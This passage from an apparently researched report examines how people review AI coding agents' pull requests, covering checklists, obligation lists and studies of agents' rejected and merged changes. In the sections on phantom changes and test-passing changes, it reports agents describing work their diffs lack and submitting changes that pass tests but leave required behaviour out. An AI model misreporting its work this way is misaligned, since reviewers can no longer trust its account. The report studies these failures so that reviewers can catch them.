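In other experiments on code, simpler aids worked better. In 2002, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood compared a checklist with reading based on use cases and reading based on abstraction, which resembles the Bosch analyst's work. They used object-oriented code, which divides a program into many interacting units, and Sabaliauskaite and colleagues report that the checklist was the most effective. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues also cite a collection of 21 data sets from requirements inspections and ten from code inspections, in which checklists did better than ad hoc or perspective-based reading. That comparison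 is weaker than one within a single experiment, because pooling experiments mixes the effect of the technique with differences between readers and documents. Still, the Bosch result is clearly not typical of all code reading, and the quality of the checklist may explain part of the difference.

### Guidance for reviewing a change

Readers at Bosch inspected whole modules, while Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested guidance for reviewing code changes with 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India. Of the 67 whose data they kept, 71.6% did not regularly review code. When they took part, 39 developers had already worked more than eight hours that day.

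Each developer reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. The first was small, with 31 displayed lines of code and three defects. The two large changes each covered seven files. One had 490 lines and nine defects, and the other had 233 lines and ten defects.

One group worked without guidance. A second had a checklist of 18 items, with at least one item relevant to each defect. A third had a guided checklist, which presented the same items one at a time for each class (a unit of Java code) and each method (a function within a class). The tool highlighted the code to check, and the reviewer had to mark each item as checked before moving on.

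Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues found no strong overall relationship between guidance and performance. The developers found few defects regardless of the help they had. The guided checklist was associated with a higher detection rate on the small change, while the plain checklist was associated with a higher detection rate and more defects found per hour on the 233-line change.

The result for the guided checklist is fragile because finding one more defect in the small change raised a reviewer's detection rate by 33 percentage points, and the guided group began with only 16 people, compared with 30 in the unguided group. The larger changes showed no similar benefit, perhaps because the tool repeated its items for every class and method, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

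The guided checklist also didn't require reviewers to build anything. It set the order in which they examined the code, which is only part of what a perspective-based procedure does. It covered only the classes and methods in the change, so it couldn't lead a reviewer to a file that the author should have edited but didn't.

The researchers had expected guidance to help by reducing mental effort, but reviewers who reported more mental load tended to do better. The researchers suggest that inexperienced reviewers may need that effort to find anything. If so, making a review feel easier may be the wrong goal, and the extra work of building a model is not necessarily a drawback.

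### Telling reviewers what to look for

A much simpler instruction had a large effect in *Less is More*, an online experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022). They asked 150 people, 65% of whom reviewed code daily, to review a 160-line Java change that let users register for a website. The change had two security vulnerabilities. It could write a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

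A control group received no special instructions. The other three groups learned that the researchers were interested in security and received a definition of a vulnerability. One of those three also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a tailored checklist with seven items that all applied to the change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
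|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but its own count is 28 out of 41, which is 68%.

Braz and colleagues conclude that reviewers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That number is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of finds to misses in each group. The effect on the detection rate is smaller but still very large, at about four and a half times the control group's rate. Counting both vulnerabilities, the control group made 8 of 66 possible finds (12%) and the other groups made 127 of 234 (54%).

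Neither checklist significantly improved on the simple instruction. With around 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of ten percentage points, but not one as large as the gain from mentioning security. The researchers also wrote the tailored checklist knowing which vulnerabilities were in the code, an advantage that a real checklist would rarely have.

Reviewers in the control group who missed the logged password most often said they had been focusing on something other than security, such as the structure of the code. Most of the reviewers who were told to focus on security but still missed the outdated method said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it, which an instruction about where to focus can't supply.

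In an ordinary pull request, telling reviewers to focus on security might lead them to overlook a missing test or a wrong calculation. This experiment could not detect that effect because the researchers had removed other known problems from the change.

### Who is likely to benefit

The case for step-by-step procedures is strongest for people who understand the code but have no regular method for inspecting it. The Bosch developers rated themselves as experienced in C and had previously done only informal checks. They also had a trustworthy specification and as much time as they wanted. An experienced developer reviewing an agent's change in an unfamiliar part of a project might benefit similarly if they had something equally reliable to compare the change with.

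Less experienced reviewers may need help understanding a change before they need help finding defects in it. In the experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, participants correctly answered an average of 1.45 of four comprehension questions on the 490-line change and 1.37 of three on the 233-line one. Reviewers who do not know what a change does will have trouble judging whether it is complete, even if a tool shows them every method in turn. Describing each function in writing, as the Bosch analysts did, would address that problem more directly, but nobody in these experiments tried it on a change.

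For people who review code every day, a short instruction about what to look for is better to try first. It takes almost no time, and it accounted for nearly all the benefit in the security experiment. The result may not extend to omissions, because a reviewer told to look for missing work also needs to know what the agent should have done.

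## Establishing what the agent was asked to do

A reviewer needs to know what the agent was asked to do before looking for missing work. In the inspection experiments, reviewers either inspected the written specification itself, as at NASA, or checked code against it, as at Bosch.

Someone can read a task prompt for defects before the agent starts, or a reviewer can use it afterwards to judge the diff.

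### Before the agent starts or after it finishes

Reading the prompt first more closely matches the requirements experiments, because the text is in ordinary English, no code exists yet, and the tester's questions apply almost unchanged. Suppose the prompt is "Add CSV export to the invoices page". Anyone who tries to write a test for it soon needs to know which invoices belong in the file and how the dates should look. The requester can answer these questions before there is any code to change.

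The NASA experiment is still only loosely comparable. Its specifications were long enough for their requirements to contradict each other, while this prompt has only one requirement. And even a careful reading of the prompt cannot show whether the agent later followed it.

Reading the diff afterwards is more like the Bosch inspections, except that the Bosch developers had a specification they could trust. Someone reviewing an agent's change often has to reconstruct the specification and may get it wrong. If the requester lists the requirements for the change before the agent starts, they can use the list to improve the prompt, and the reviewer can later check the diff against it.

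### How much a prompt leaves out

Real prompts leave out a lot, even though they are not especially short. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected records of almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) took the first request from each session in an earlier release of that collection, kept the 718 that were for software tasks, and used a language model to classify what they contained.

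These requests averaged 1,427 characters, or roughly 240 words, but 88% of them gave only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date. That compares with 7% of the problem descriptions in two widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks for coding agents). About 5% of the real requests stated the desired behaviour for a bug fix or the reason for wanting a feature.

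*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 74,998 messages from developers to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two AI assistants that work inside a code editor. A third of the messages had 50 characters or fewer, while 9% had more than 1,000, and some of the long ones were mostly pasted error logs. Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters, though long messages probably raise that average.

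The opening message is often only part of the request. Tang and colleagues found that 6% of messages asked for something new, 25% asked for adjustments to existing or unfinished code, and 7% redirected an assistant whose code ran but didn't do what the developer wanted. Developers added requirements as they went and sometimes reversed earlier ones. One wrote, "Can we convert back to cmdliner?" A reviewer who reads only the first prompt would hold the agent to a decision the developer had since dropped.

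Clients who hire human programmers also add requirements late. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations between clients and freelancers on the freelance marketplace Upwork. When clients revealed requirements after their initial request, an average of 69% of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came later, possibly after work had begun.

Both collections of agent sessions come from developers who let a tool save their conversations to public repositories. Two-thirds of the repositories that Tang and colleagues studied had only one contributor. Companies may write more detailed issues for their agents, particularly when several people have to agree on the work first.

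### What agents do about the gaps

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Many turns were routine, such as explaining a piece of code, so the 3% figure is not enough by itself to show that the agent asked too little. But with so much pushback, it seems likely that asking more often would sometimes have helped.

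The harm from carrying on without asking depends on what is missing. Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark problems to resemble real requests and gave both versions to seven language models. The share of problems solved was an average of 6.4 percentage points lower with the sparser, rewritten version, falling by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

With four of the models, Kim and colleagues also removed one kind of information at a time. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered scores on bug fixes by an average of 8.0 points. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's system and other extras lowered them by only 1.8 points altogether. Agents can probably work out much of that from the repository. The study did not include the strongest models available. It also counted a problem as solved if the code passed the benchmark's tests, so the results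 don't reveal omissions that no test covers.

Missing information hurt agents' performance far more in the experiment by Li and colleagues. They built 100 tasks from Upwork jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, and gave agents an incomplete request for new software. Another AI system played the client and used the full requirements to answer the agent's questions. The agent had to ask all its questions before it started coding. The table gives the share of tasks in which the finished software passed every test, for the two models tested under all three conditions.

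| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. These clients were unusually helpful, since another AI system checked each answer for accuracy and completeness before the agent received it. The condition in the first row was also harsher than it looks, because the tests expected particular inputs and outputs, and an agent that couldn't ask about them might fail even with a sensible program.

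The agents in this experiment were building new software, with only a starter project to consult. An agent adding an export to an existing invoices page has a repository of examples, which may be why sparse requests did less harm in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

### Gaps that don't stop the work

An agent may get stuck if its instructions leave out the goal, but it can still finish the job if they leave out a restriction. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these cases on 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs. The researchers removed each task's goal, background information or constraints, or made them ambiguous. They then ran five models with each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work.

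When the goal was unclear or missing, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often than with full instructions. With unclear or missing constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

The second drop is so large partly because Huang and colleagues judged every run against the full set of constraints, including those the agent had never received, and supplied tools that would break them. The agents were not necessarily careless, but a reviewer faces the same difficulty with a pull request, because work that ignores an unstated restriction can look finished. For example, an agent can produce a perfectly good CSV file without checking whether the user has permission to see the invoices.

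Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' own questions could have helped if someone had answered them. Wherever an agent had asked for clarification, they replaced its result with the average result of the same agent on the same task with full instructions. The overall gain is

*c* × (*F* − *J*),

where *c* is the share of runs in which the agent asked, *F* is the average success rate with full instructions for those runs, and *J* is their actual success rate. Suppose agents ask in 10% of runs, and full instructions would raise success in those runs from 20% to 80%. Overall success would then rise by six points.

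By this estimate, answering agents' questions could help them finish incomplete work but would leave most constraint violations in place. That makes sense if agents mainly ask when they can't continue. A team that relies on its agent to ask questions may therefore get help with unclear goals but little warning about missing restrictions.

### Specifications written for agents

The difference between 49% and 75% in the Upwork experiment is a good argument for writing requirements down. Tang and colleagues describe two tools for this, GitHub Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, in which documents such as a design and a task list guide the agent's work. Some developers do something similar by asking their assistant to write planning files that it follows in the same session or a later one.

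A specification can serve as the missing reference only if it correctly states what the developer wanted. When an agent writes the specification from a thin prompt, it has to fill the same gaps as when it writes the code. If it leaves out translations both times, the code will match the specification, and a reviewer comparing the two will find nothing wrong. Tang and colleagues point out that the developer now has to check that the document captures the intention, in addition to checking that the code is correct and that the agent's actions follow the document.

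The complete requirements that Li and colleagues used came from records of what real clients had wanted, and two people checked that they were consistent with the tests. The results therefore show the effect that a good specification can have, not the effect of one that an agent has expanded from a single sentence.

Even with the good specifications, a quarter or more of the tasks remained unsolved. Li and colleagues questioned nine models about individual requirements in a separate run, after the models had finished asking the client questions. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, depending on the model, the explanation was correct but the code failed the corresponding test. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent has met a requirement just because it can describe it accurately.

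More detail in a prompt can also make the code worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 47 programming problems on which less precise prompts consistently produced better code. In one case, a stated range for the input numbers led the model to expect its input in the wrong format. These self-contained puzzles are very different from a change to a company's invoicing system, and the Upwork results suggest the opposite for large jobs. Still, it seems sensible to give the agent requirements that someone has confirmed and leave out incidental detail.

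### Can something be missing if nobody asked for it?

One could argue that missing translations are not a defect if nobody asked for them, and that the reviewer wants a bigger feature. On this view, a reviewer who has only a one-sentence prompt to check against can find wrong content but hardly any omissions. It would be unfair to judge the agent's work against requirements written afterwards, because the reviewer could keep adding more.

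Reviewers already judge changes against requirements that nobody wrote down. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own queues while thinking aloud. The reviewers often compared the change with the solution they expected, and sometimes with an ideal one. One reviewer read the title of a pull request that would count "lazy loads" (pieces of data that a program fetches only when it needs them) and correctly predicted that the code would count them for each request and log the result.

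The Code Review Comprehension Model divides a reviewer's understanding of a change into three layers. The specification layer holds the goals of the change, the implementation layer holds what the code does, and the annotation layer connects each goal to the code that fulfils it. In these terms, an omission is a goal with no code connected to it, so a reviewer can notice one only if their specification layer already includes that goal.

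Those goals may be harder to find when an agent wrote the change. Several of the reviewers had discussed the solution with the author beforehand, and they said this made the review more efficient. Reviewers used the pull request's title and description in 21 of the 25 reviews, the issue tracker in 11, and the discussion in 10. An agent usually writes its own description, so a reviewer who starts there will form expectations from the agent's account of its work. That account may not mention what the agent left out of the change, and it may contain false claims.

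An expectation that stays in the reviewer's head is also hard for others to correct. One reviewer said of a change, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it". That is reasonable if the expectation was complete, but a reviewer who had not expected translations would just as readily approve a change that lacked them. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues studied how these reviewers worked but did not measure how many defects they missed.

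The objection is right that reviewers need a reference to identify omissions. An experienced reviewer's expectations can serve as one, but the requester has not agreed to them and may never learn what they are. If the reviewer writes them down, the requester can correct them before anyone criticises the code for not meeting them.

### Making a list of obligations

A reviewer can build a list of obligations (what the change must do) in four steps, using the task prompt, the repository and the requester as sources. This proposed procedure is based on the findings above, but its benefit for review still needs testing.

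1. **Collect the sources.** Gather the prompt, the rest of the conversation, any linked issues and the repository's conventions. The conventions may be in a guide for contributors, in a file of standing instructions for agents (often called AGENTS.md) or in the code of similar features. If a later message changes an earlier one, the later one counts. Include comments that people added to an issue after assigning it, since GitHub's agent does not receive those.
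2. **Write down each obligation so that someone can check it.** "The file contains every invoice that matches the filters" is easier to check than "Handle filters properly".
3. **Mark each obligation as stated, implied or guessed.** A stated obligation is in the requester's own words. An implied one is not, but the reviewer can point to a rule, a consistent practice in the repository or a known property of the technology. A guessed obligation rests only on what the reviewer thinks the requester would want.
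4. **Ask the requester about the guesses.** Short questions with a proposed answer are quickest to deal with. The reviewer removes any guess that the requester rejects.

It is best to write the list before opening the agent's description or the diff, so that the agent's choices don't shape it. How the reviewer treats a gap then depends on how the item is marked. If a stated obligation is missing from the change, the reviewer can report a defect. If an implied obligation is missing, the reviewer can cite the rule or practice and ask whether there was a reason for an exception. An unconfirmed guess should go to the requester as a question.

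Another AI system can't reliably settle the guesses. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compares complete and incomplete prompts for mathematics, medical questions and coding. The complete prompts did better by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points, and the paper concludes that the missing information has to come from the user. That finding concerns prompts on their own. An agent with a repository to consult could help find implied obligations, but it still couldn't discover a preference the requester has never expressed.

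The requester and the reviewer are often the same person. In that case, confirming a guess settles a question the prompt left open, which is useful but adds no new knowledge. The repository search then matters more, because it can turn up obligations the person forgot. A colleague who uses the page could also read the list.

### Recovering requirements from existing code

Two older reading techniques can help where documentation is thin. One is stepwise abstraction. Basili and colleagues credit it to Mills and mention it as a rare exception to the lack of writing about reading techniques at the time. Much like the Bosch code analysts, the reader works out what the smallest parts of the code do and combines these descriptions until they cover the whole.

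Suppose the existing code for the invoices page does the following:

- It looks up the signed-in user's account.
- It selects the invoices that belong to that account.
- It removes those that do not match the filters on the page.
- It takes the next 50 of the remaining invoices and displays them.

The first two operations together find the invoices the user may see. The third keeps those that match the user's filters, and the fourth divides the result into pages. The whole function therefore shows the matching invoices the user may see, 50 per page.

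That sentence is a small specification that nobody had written, and it raises three points. The export must not reveal invoices that the user isn't allowed to see. It might also need to follow the filters, and to include either all the pages of results or only the one on the screen. The existing code is strong evidence for the first point, but only the requester can settle the other two.

The reviewer should not take obligations from the agent's new code in this way, because the list of obligations would then omit anything the agent left out. Abstraction is useful for describing what the new code does, so that the reviewer can compare the description with a list from other sources. Abstraction is also slow, as it was at Bosch, so for a small change it makes sense to examine only the most closely related functions.

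The other technique is tracing. A reader takes each item in a higher-level description, such as a requirement, and looks for the part of the design that carries it out. The reader marks both when they match. Afterward, an unmarked requirement may be missing from the design, and an unmarked part of the design may be something nobody asked for.

To apply tracing to an agent's change, the reviewer checks the diff against the list of obligations, rather than a design against a higher-level description. Tracing can also help build the list. If the customers page already has an export, the reviewer can go through the export's parts (the button, the permission check, the tests, the entry in the help pages) and ask whether each needs a counterpart on the invoices page.

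Experienced reviewers seem to use informal versions of both tracing and abstraction. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed them starting from a goal and looking for the code that met it, as in tracing, and starting from a piece of code and working out its purpose, as in abstraction. The formal techniques add a written record, which makes it easier to see which goals have no code.

### Ten obligations from one sentence

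Applied to "Add CSV export to the invoices page", the procedure might produce the following list. The repository is invented, like the prompt.

| Obligation | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user can download the invoices as a CSV file | Stated | The prompt |
| 2. The file follows the filters active on the page | Guessed | The page follows them, but an export could include everything |
| 3. The file includes all pages of results | Guessed | The user might want only the 50 invoices on the screen |
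| 4. The export checks the user's permission | Implied | All existing code that reads invoices does so |
| 5. Commas, quotation marks and line breaks in the data do not break the file | Implied | CSV uses these characters to separate fields and rows, so the data needs escaping |
| 6. Dates and currency amounts have the same format as on the page | Guessed | An accounting program might need a different format |
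| 7. The user sees a message if the export fails | Implied | Other actions on the page show one |
| 8. The change includes automated tests | Implied | The contributors' guide requires them |
| 9. New text on the page is available in every supported language | Implied | All existing labels have translations |
| 10. The help pages describe the export | Guessed | They cover some features but not others |

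Only the first obligation is in the prompt. A tester reading the prompt before the agent started would probably ask about the second, third and sixth, since the expected contents of the file are hard to write down without those answers. The tester would be less likely to think of translations or help pages, which don't affect the file. Those come from looking at how the project handles other features.

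The five implied obligations need no answer from the requester unless there is a reason to depart from the project's usual practice, so four questions are left. If the requester wants the filters to apply, all pages in the file, the same formats as on the page, and a short entry in the help pages, all ten obligations remain, and the reviewer can check the change against each of them.

There may still be an eleventh requirement. If some customers have hundreds of thousands of invoices, the export may need a size limit or a way to run in the background. The reviewer couldn't infer this from the prompt or the page's code, and would have to know about those customers or ask someone who does.

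## Deciding what to look for: how agents leave work incomplete

A reviewer with a list of obligations knows what a change must contain but not which items an agent is most likely to have missed. Defect-based reading could direct the reviewer to those items if its defect classes suit agents' work, but Porter and colleagues took their classes from a general classification of faults in human-written requirements documents.

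Most of the evidence on agents' pull requests comes from one dataset, AIDev. It contains pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in public GitHub repositories between late December 2024 and the end of July 2025. Several research groups have sampled it, so their results are not fully independent. The results also describe agents that are now more than a year old.

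### Descriptions that claim missing work

A phantom change is one that the description claims but the diff does not contain. For example, the description of the invoice export might mention translations that are missing from the diff.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev. They gave each one a similarity score from 0 to 1:

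*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The scope term measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of code changed. The file term measures whether the pull request changed the kinds of file that its description mentions, such as tests. The task term measures whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as high inconsistency, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below that threshold.

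Two annotators classified the mismatches in 432 pull requests that were partly or wholly inconsistent, out of 974 with manual labels. Phantom changes made up 45.4% of the 432. Another 22.0% had descriptions that understated the scope by leaving out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic text. These are shares of the mismatches, not of all pull requests, and 374 of the 974 were in the sample only because the score had flagged them.

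The score flagged 8.7% of Copilot's pull requests but only 0.4% of Devin's. Phantom changes accounted for 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, and many of them probably came from sessions that stopped early. Projects accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's highly inconsistent pull requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it" and to check that the diff is not empty, which doesn't require a reading technique.

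Copilot also distorts the main result on acceptance. Projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others, but 234 of the 406 inconsistent ones came from Copilot. Without Copilot, the rates calculated from the paper's figures are 62% (107 of 172) and a little over 82%. The gap shrinks from about 52 percentage points to about 20, although Gong and colleagues still found an association between inconsistency and acceptance after controlling for the agent, the task and the size of the change. The 62% rate is more worrying for reviewers than the 28.3%, because other agents' mismatched descriptions seem to get through often.

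### Why 1.7% is a rough figure

Gong and colleagues checked their score against 600 pull requests that two people had labelled by hand. Its precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 0.548, so it missed almost half of the clearly misaligned ones. Those figures correspond to 23 misaligned pull requests found, 19 missed and eight false alarms.

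A simple correction multiplies the flagged share by precision and divides it by recall:

1.75% × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 2.4%.

This assumes that the score works as well on the whole collection as on the 600, which is doubtful because the researchers stratified the sample by score, agent and task, and the score flagged about 5% of it, three times the share in the full collection. Applying the miss rate among the sample's unflagged pull requests (19 of 569) to the 22,841 unflagged ones in the collection instead gives a total of about 4.6%. Neither estimate is exact, but the true share is probably a few percent.

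Even a perfect score of this kind would not measure whether the work is complete. If the description doesn't mention the missing work, it still agrees with the diff, so a reviewer can find the omission only by checking the list of obligations.

The study has no human baseline either. Gong and colleagues mention earlier research on cases where developers' commit messages (short notes attached to changes) don't match the code, so the problem is not unique to agents. We don't know whether people make phantom claims in pull requests less often than agents do.

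### What rejected pull requests reveal

Reviewers sometimes explain why they rejected a pull request, but incomplete work was rarely the main reason in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible. The main reason was an incomplete implementation in 15 and an incorrect one in 19. More failed automated tests or builds (99), duplicated other work (142), or were closed without any meaningful human attention (228).

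Incomplete work appears more often in studies of bug fixes. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) classes 50 of 326 unmerged fixes (15.3%) as incorrect or incomplete. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers 306 rejected fixes from every agent except Codex. It classes 17 as incorrect, a category that includes incomplete changes, and two more as partial fixes.

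Two other studies did not count incomplete work separately. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) looked for visible signs that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected its own set of Claude Code pull requests from February to April 2025.

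| Study | Rejected pull requests | Incomplete work | No clear reason or no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562, all tasks | 15 (2.7%) | 228 (40.6%) |
| Alam and colleagues | 326, bug fixes | 50 (15.3%), including incorrect fixes | 28 (8.6%) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306, bug fixes | 19 (6.2%), including incorrect fixes | 151 (49.3%) |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353, all tasks | Not separate; 126 (35.7%) showed an agent failure | 117 (33.1%) |
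| Watanabe and colleagues | 92, all tasks | No such category | 59 (64.1%) |

Much of the difference between the two studies of bug fixes comes from the last column, because Abujadallah and colleagues could not find a reason for about half of their sample. Without those cases, incorrect and incomplete fixes make up 12% of the rest (19 of 155), much closer to the 15.3%. The mix of agents also matters, since 30 of the cases Alam and colleagues found came from Copilot.

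A reviewer can't learn much from these categories about what the agents left out. "Incomplete" might mean a missing test, an unhandled input or half a feature, and most of the studies group incomplete fixes with wrong ones. The categories are therefore too coarse a starting point for a defect-based procedure.

### Seven reasons found only among agents

In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people by reading 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from human developers. Seven reasons for rejection appeared only among the agents' pull requests, which seems like evidence of a distinct pattern of error.

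The seven categories do not include incompleteness. Four are that the change was too large, added no value, was too complex, or should wait until later. Two others could hardly apply to people, namely a lack of confidence in AI-generated code and an agent's lack of access to information it needed, such as private data or another repository. The last is "not sure", for comments that the researchers could not interpret.

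The human sample is also small. Oversized pull requests accounted for eight of the 545 agent rejections. If they were equally common among human rejections, a sample of 109 would still contain none about 20% of the time. A reason that occurred only once among the agent rejections would be missing from such a sample 82% of the time. The researchers found no explanation for 67.9% of all rejections, which left only 41 human cases to compare. They warn that the samples may be too small to support strong claims about differences.

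There were only two cases of missing access, but they are relevant to omissions because an agent that can't open a second repository can't make the matching change there. A human contributor may also lack access, but is perhaps more likely to know that the other repository exists and ask someone.

### Omissions that nobody notices

Rejection studies have small samples, but a more basic problem is that an omission can lead to a rejection only if someone notices it. The omissions that most concern a reviewer are the ones people usually miss.

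Suppose agents submit 1,000 pull requests, and 100 of them lack something required. Reviewers notice the gap in 30, get 20 repaired, and reject the other 10. A study of rejections would find 10 omissions, although another 70 had been merged unnoticed. If a new reading technique helped reviewers notice 60 of the 100 gaps, rejections for incomplete work would probably rise, and the agents would look worse even though their work had not changed.

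Figures for merged pull requests suggest the gap could be large. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 of them and found no visible feedback or corrections from a reviewer in 288 (79.1%). In 28, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28, a reviewer added corrections before merging. Reviewers commonly addressed missing tests, build settings or project conventions. Rejection figures therefore exclude some omissions because reviewers repair them.

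Someone may have read the code without leaving a record, and some of the 288 changes were no doubt complete. But review is often light. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review.

A defect-based procedure that drew its classes from rejected pull requests would direct reviewers to defects that other reviewers already notice. Laitenberger and colleagues found the same fault in checklists.

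### Passing the tests without finishing the job

One way to avoid the selection problem is to have experts review changes that have already passed automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports the largest such review discussed here. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes addressed real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a change counts as solving an issue if it passes the tests.

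Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for disagreement among them. The adjustment was necessary because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. Reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other code and failures of core functionality (unsolved issues or bugs). According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many rejections were for functional errors rather than style.

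METR does not count omissions separately. It also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, so the results leave out one of the most common omissions in a change. Unlike most human contributors, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR warns against treating the result as a fair comparison with people. The newest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025.

A small pilot in *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) separates omissions from damage more clearly. Claude Code attempted five problems from astropy, an astronomy library. Two of its changes kept every existing test passing but lacked the behaviour that the issue required, and two others broke tests that had passed before. Five attempts are too few to establish a rate, but they show why existing tests can't be relied on to reveal missing behaviour, since those tests check what the program already did.

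New tests may not show that the work is complete either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' fixes for slow code in AIDev. More than a third of them changed tests, but only one in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged fixes with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. A reviewer who ticks off "includes automated tests" because the diff contains a test file could therefore overlook that the important test is missing.

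Comparing an agent's change with a human solution can reveal such gaps. *SWE-Serve* (2026) measures how many lines, files and functions an agent's change lacks relative to the version the project merged, but cautions that a correct alternative may have a different scope. A reviewer who expected edits to five files and sees only two has the same difficulty telling whether the change is incomplete.

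### What turns up after merging

Defects found later can show what reviewers missed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests in AIDev for 30 days and looked for later pull requests that repaired them. Two annotators labelled a sample of possible repairs, and a language model judged the rest. A person checked a sample of the cases the model called repairs and found that 90% were correct.

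In the period that covered both groups, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests (74 of 2,012) needed a repair, compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is the best direct evidence that agents' merged work needs more fixing, although the overall difference is only 1.34 percentage points.

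The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provides less evidence about omissions. It counted a later pull request as a repair only if it carried a "fix" label and edited at least one of the same files. If an agent forgot to add a message to the payment page and someone added it later, the repair might edit only the payment page's file, which the agent never changed, so it would not count. The researchers acknowledge that their method misses repairs in other files and treat their rates as minimums. Using the same rules for people and agents makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show which group misses more files that needed changes.

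*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study inside one company, found no similar difference. Developers opened a bug fix within a week of their AI-labelled pull requests 5.3 percentage points more often than after their other pull requests. They also opened new feature requests 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were busier. With the study's controls, the two effects differed by 0.3 points (p = 0.78).

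The comparison assumes that repairing defects does not produce feature requests. That assumption is reasonable for wrong content but doubtful for omissions, since a developer who adds forgotten translations might well label the work a feature. The paper had no data on which files changed and calls the result suggestive. The company study weakens the case that agents cause more repairs in general, but it could have missed extra work to finish what agents left out.

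Automated quality-checking tools can't establish whether an agent's work is complete. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used such a tool on 1,210 merged fixes by agents and concluded that merging does not reliably indicate quality. The tool looks for known problems in code that exists, so it would not detect that the invoice export was missing a permission check.

### How different are people's mistakes?

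In one of the closest comparisons of agents' and people's pull requests, Watanabe and colleagues matched 567 pull requests written with Claude Code to 567 that the same developers had written without it in the same repositories. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human-written ones. Of those merged, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the human-written ones needed no revision. The amount of revision in the rest did not differ significantly between the two groups.

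Tests were part of the purpose of 18.8% of Claude Code's merged pull requests and 4.5% of the human ones. A review procedure designed to catch missing tests may therefore suit human pull requests better, while for Claude Code's it may be more useful to ask whether the tests check the right thing. Claude Code's descriptions were also longer, with a median of 355 words against 56 for the human ones, so reviewers had more claims to verify.

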